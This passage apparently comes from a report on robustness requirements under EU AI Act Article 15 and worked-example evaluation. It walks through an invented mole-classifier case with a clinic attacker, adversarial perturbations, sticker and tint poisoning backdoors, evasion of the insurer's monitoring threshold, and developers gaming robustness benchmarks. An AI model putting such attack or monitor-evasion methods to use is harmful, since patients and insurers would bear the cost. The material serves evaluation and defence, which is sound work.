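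Following a standard is voluntary, but it can make compliance easier to show. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a system built to the standard meets the corresponding requirements. Until a standard is listed, a developer has to argue from the text of Article 15 that the system complies.

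NIST's Risk Management Framework is voluntary and does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept. It treats the acceptable level as dependent on the setting and leaves the choice to organisations, subject to any laws or industry rules that apply to them. It does advise them to safely stop developing or using a system if severe harm is occurring or imminent, until they can manage the risk. The main difference from the AI Act is that, under the Act, a regulator can overrule a company by finding that its risk limit was too lax.

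### A worked decision: a classifier for skin moles

In this invented example, a company sells a classifier that labels photographs of moles "suspicious" or "harmless". The classifier is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so the relevant date is 2 August 2028. Forty clinics use it, and each uploads 2,500 photographs a year, 50 of which show cancer. If the label is "suspicious", a doctor at the clinic examines the mole and may remove it, and an insurer pays the clinic €400 for the removal.

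**Threat model.** The attacker is a clinic that wants harmless moles labelled suspicious so that it can charge for removing them. It can change every brightness value in a picture by up to 8/255, or take up to ten new photographs with different lighting and angles. As a worst case, the testers assume the clinic knows the model's weights. The clinic can also poison the training data. Of the 100,000 training pictures, 36 clinics supplied 2,500 each and a data broker sold the company the other 10,000. An outside panel of doctors labels the pictures, so a clinic cannot mislabel its own. The threat model excludes the company's staff, because the company relies on access controls and logs to guard against them.

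The company compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one, and sets each model's threshold to find 95% of cancers without an attack. The test set has 400 cancers and 1,600 harmless moles. The testers use AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on the files.

| Harmless moles labelled harmless | Standard model (%) | Defended model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92 | 90 |
| Altered files | 2 | 65 |
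| New photographs | 58 | 70 |
| Attacker uses whichever works | 1 | 61 |

The defended model's robust accuracy on harmless moles is 61%. A dishonest clinic could therefore get 39% of them labelled suspicious, compared with 10% for an honest clinic.

**Poisoning and data origin.** In a trial, the company put a sticker in the corner of 500 training pictures of real cancers, the same number that one clinic had supplied. The defended model then labelled 71% of harmless moles as suspicious when their pictures had the sticker. Cropping every picture to the mole brought this back to 10%. But when the company used a faint blue tint instead of a sticker, the backdoor still worked on 37% of harmless moles after cropping.

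The company can trace the clinics' pictures to dated records, but not the broker's 10,000. It built the classifier on a network downloaded from the internet. The file's hash matches the publisher's, but the publisher's original may contain a backdoor.

No certificate covers the model the company wants to sell. For test-time attacks, the allowed change to a 224 by 224 colour picture can be about four times the largest L2 radius in the ImageNet smoothing results. For poisoning, the company trained 37 networks, one for each clinic and one for the broker's pictures, and let them vote. The vote was certified to classify 80% of harmless moles correctly even if one source was dishonest, but it found only 86% of cancers. It would have missed 180 more of the 2,000 cancers a year, so the company rejected it. The certificate also would not have covered the downloaded network, which all 37 shared.

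The defense has side effects. The defended model sends about 1,960 more harmless moles a year to a doctor than the standard model would. It may also be worse for people with dark skin, since it found 33 of the 40 test cancers on dark skin and the standard model found 37. That difference could be chance, but it is large enough to justify a bigger test. The defense also raises the advantage of a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training data, from 8 to 21 percentage points.

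**Measures outside the model.** Nolte and colleagues stress that Article 15 applies to whole systems, so an evaluator should count these too:

- A clinic sees only the label, not the model's confidence, and may upload each mole three times.
- The insurer investigates any clinic with more than 90 "suspicious" results in a quarter. An honest clinic gets about 73, give or take 8 or so by chance.
- An independent doctor examines a random sample of patients before removal. Patients can also ask to see a doctor about a mole labelled harmless.

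The doctors may not count towards compliance with paragraph 5, because it mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues point out this gap, though the draft standard also covers organisational measures.

**Remaining risk.** A clinic that attacks every picture could add about 180 unnecessary removals in a quarter before the insurer investigates. With the standard model it could add about 560, so the defence is useful even with monitoring. A more careful clinic that stayed just below the limit of 90 could add about 17 removals a quarter, or 68 a year, and might never be caught. If four of the 40 clinics did this, they would carry out 272 unnecessary removals a year and charge the insurer about €109,000. These estimates ignore the random checks and the limit of three uploads, both of which would lower them.

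### Two evaluators, two verdicts

Evaluator A passes the system. Even if one clinic in ten cheats, the expected harm is a few hundred minor operations a year, and the insurer can recover money from any clinic it catches. The tint backdoor adds little to this harm, because it works on 37% of harmless moles and a clinic can already succeed with 39% by altering files or taking new photographs. A asks for a larger test on dark skin within six months.

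Evaluator B fails the classifier because of the broker's pictures. The poisoning trial tested only backdoors that make the classifier call harmless moles suspicious. Someone could have planted one that makes it call cancers harmless, and if the trigger were a faint blue tint, an ordinary camera might produce it by accident. If the tint appeared in pictures of 5% of the 2,000 cancers a year, or 100 cancers, and the backdoor worked on 37% of those, the classifier would miss 37 of them instead of the usual five. B wants the company to remove the broker's 10,000 pictures, retrain the model and repeat the tests before anyone uses it.

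Evaluator A accepts this arithmetic but thinks such a backdoor is very unlikely because nobody has an obvious reason to plant it. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected harm is 0.032 extra missed cancers a year. Evaluator B replies that the company has no evidence for that figure or any other, because it does not know who supplied the pictures. The evaluators disagree about a probability that none of the tests measured, and about what to do when nobody can estimate it. Article 15 does not settle this, because "acceptable" could mean either a low expected harm or the absence of any serious unexamined danger.

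B's caution could also do harm. If retraining without the broker's pictures lowered the share of cancers found from 95% to 94.5%, the classifier would miss ten more cancers a year, over 300 times A's estimate of the expected harm from the backdoor. The company could check by retraining the model once without the pictures, which takes little enough compute for a classifier of this size to do before arguing further. If accuracy stays the same, A has no reason to object to removing the pictures. If it falls, the company can look for replacement pictures with known origins.

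Whichever verdict prevails, it applies only to the system as tested. The company should repeat the relevant tests when:

- it adds training data or changes the downloaded network, which calls for new poisoning trials as well as new attack tests
- researchers publish a stronger attack on this kind of defence
- the clinics change cameras or the upload software
- the insurer finds a clinic cheating in a way the threat model left out
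- the classifier gets a new use, such as giving advice directly to patients, who have different motives from clinics

### Does a pass mark encourage cheating?

One objection to pass marks is that developers will optimise for the test. Nolte and colleagues call for research on "robustness hacking", which they compare to developers choosing whichever fairness measure makes their model look best. They note that researchers often judge robustness by how little accuracy falls under attack. A pass mark based on that measure would favour a worse model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 58% over the mole classifier, whose accuracy falls from 90% to 61% on harmless moles.

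A fixed test of robust accuracy has a similar weakness. If regulators required 60% for changes of 8/255, the company could train against those changes and pass with its 65% on altered files. This has happened with research benchmarks, where several defences scored well under standard attacks and then failed against adaptive ones. A clinic could therefore also test the system on new photographs or with changes of 12/255.

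The best reply is that a published threat model makes the claim checkable. "Our classifier is robust" is too vague to refute. But if the company states that 61% of harmless moles keep the right label against changes of up to 8/255 or ten new photographs, one better attack can prove that figure wrong. Critics can also argue that clinics can do more than the threat model allows. Without a stated limit, the company could dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic.

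This works only if someone outside the company can run the tests. Researchers could break published defences because they had the code or the weights, but a medical company may keep both secret. Under the AI Act, the company's technical documentation goes to regulators and assessors, not to the public. An assessor should therefore have full access to the model, employ people to design new attacks, and keep some test pictures secret. The company should publish its threat model and results but not the insurer's limit of 90, since a clinic that knows the limit can stay just below it.
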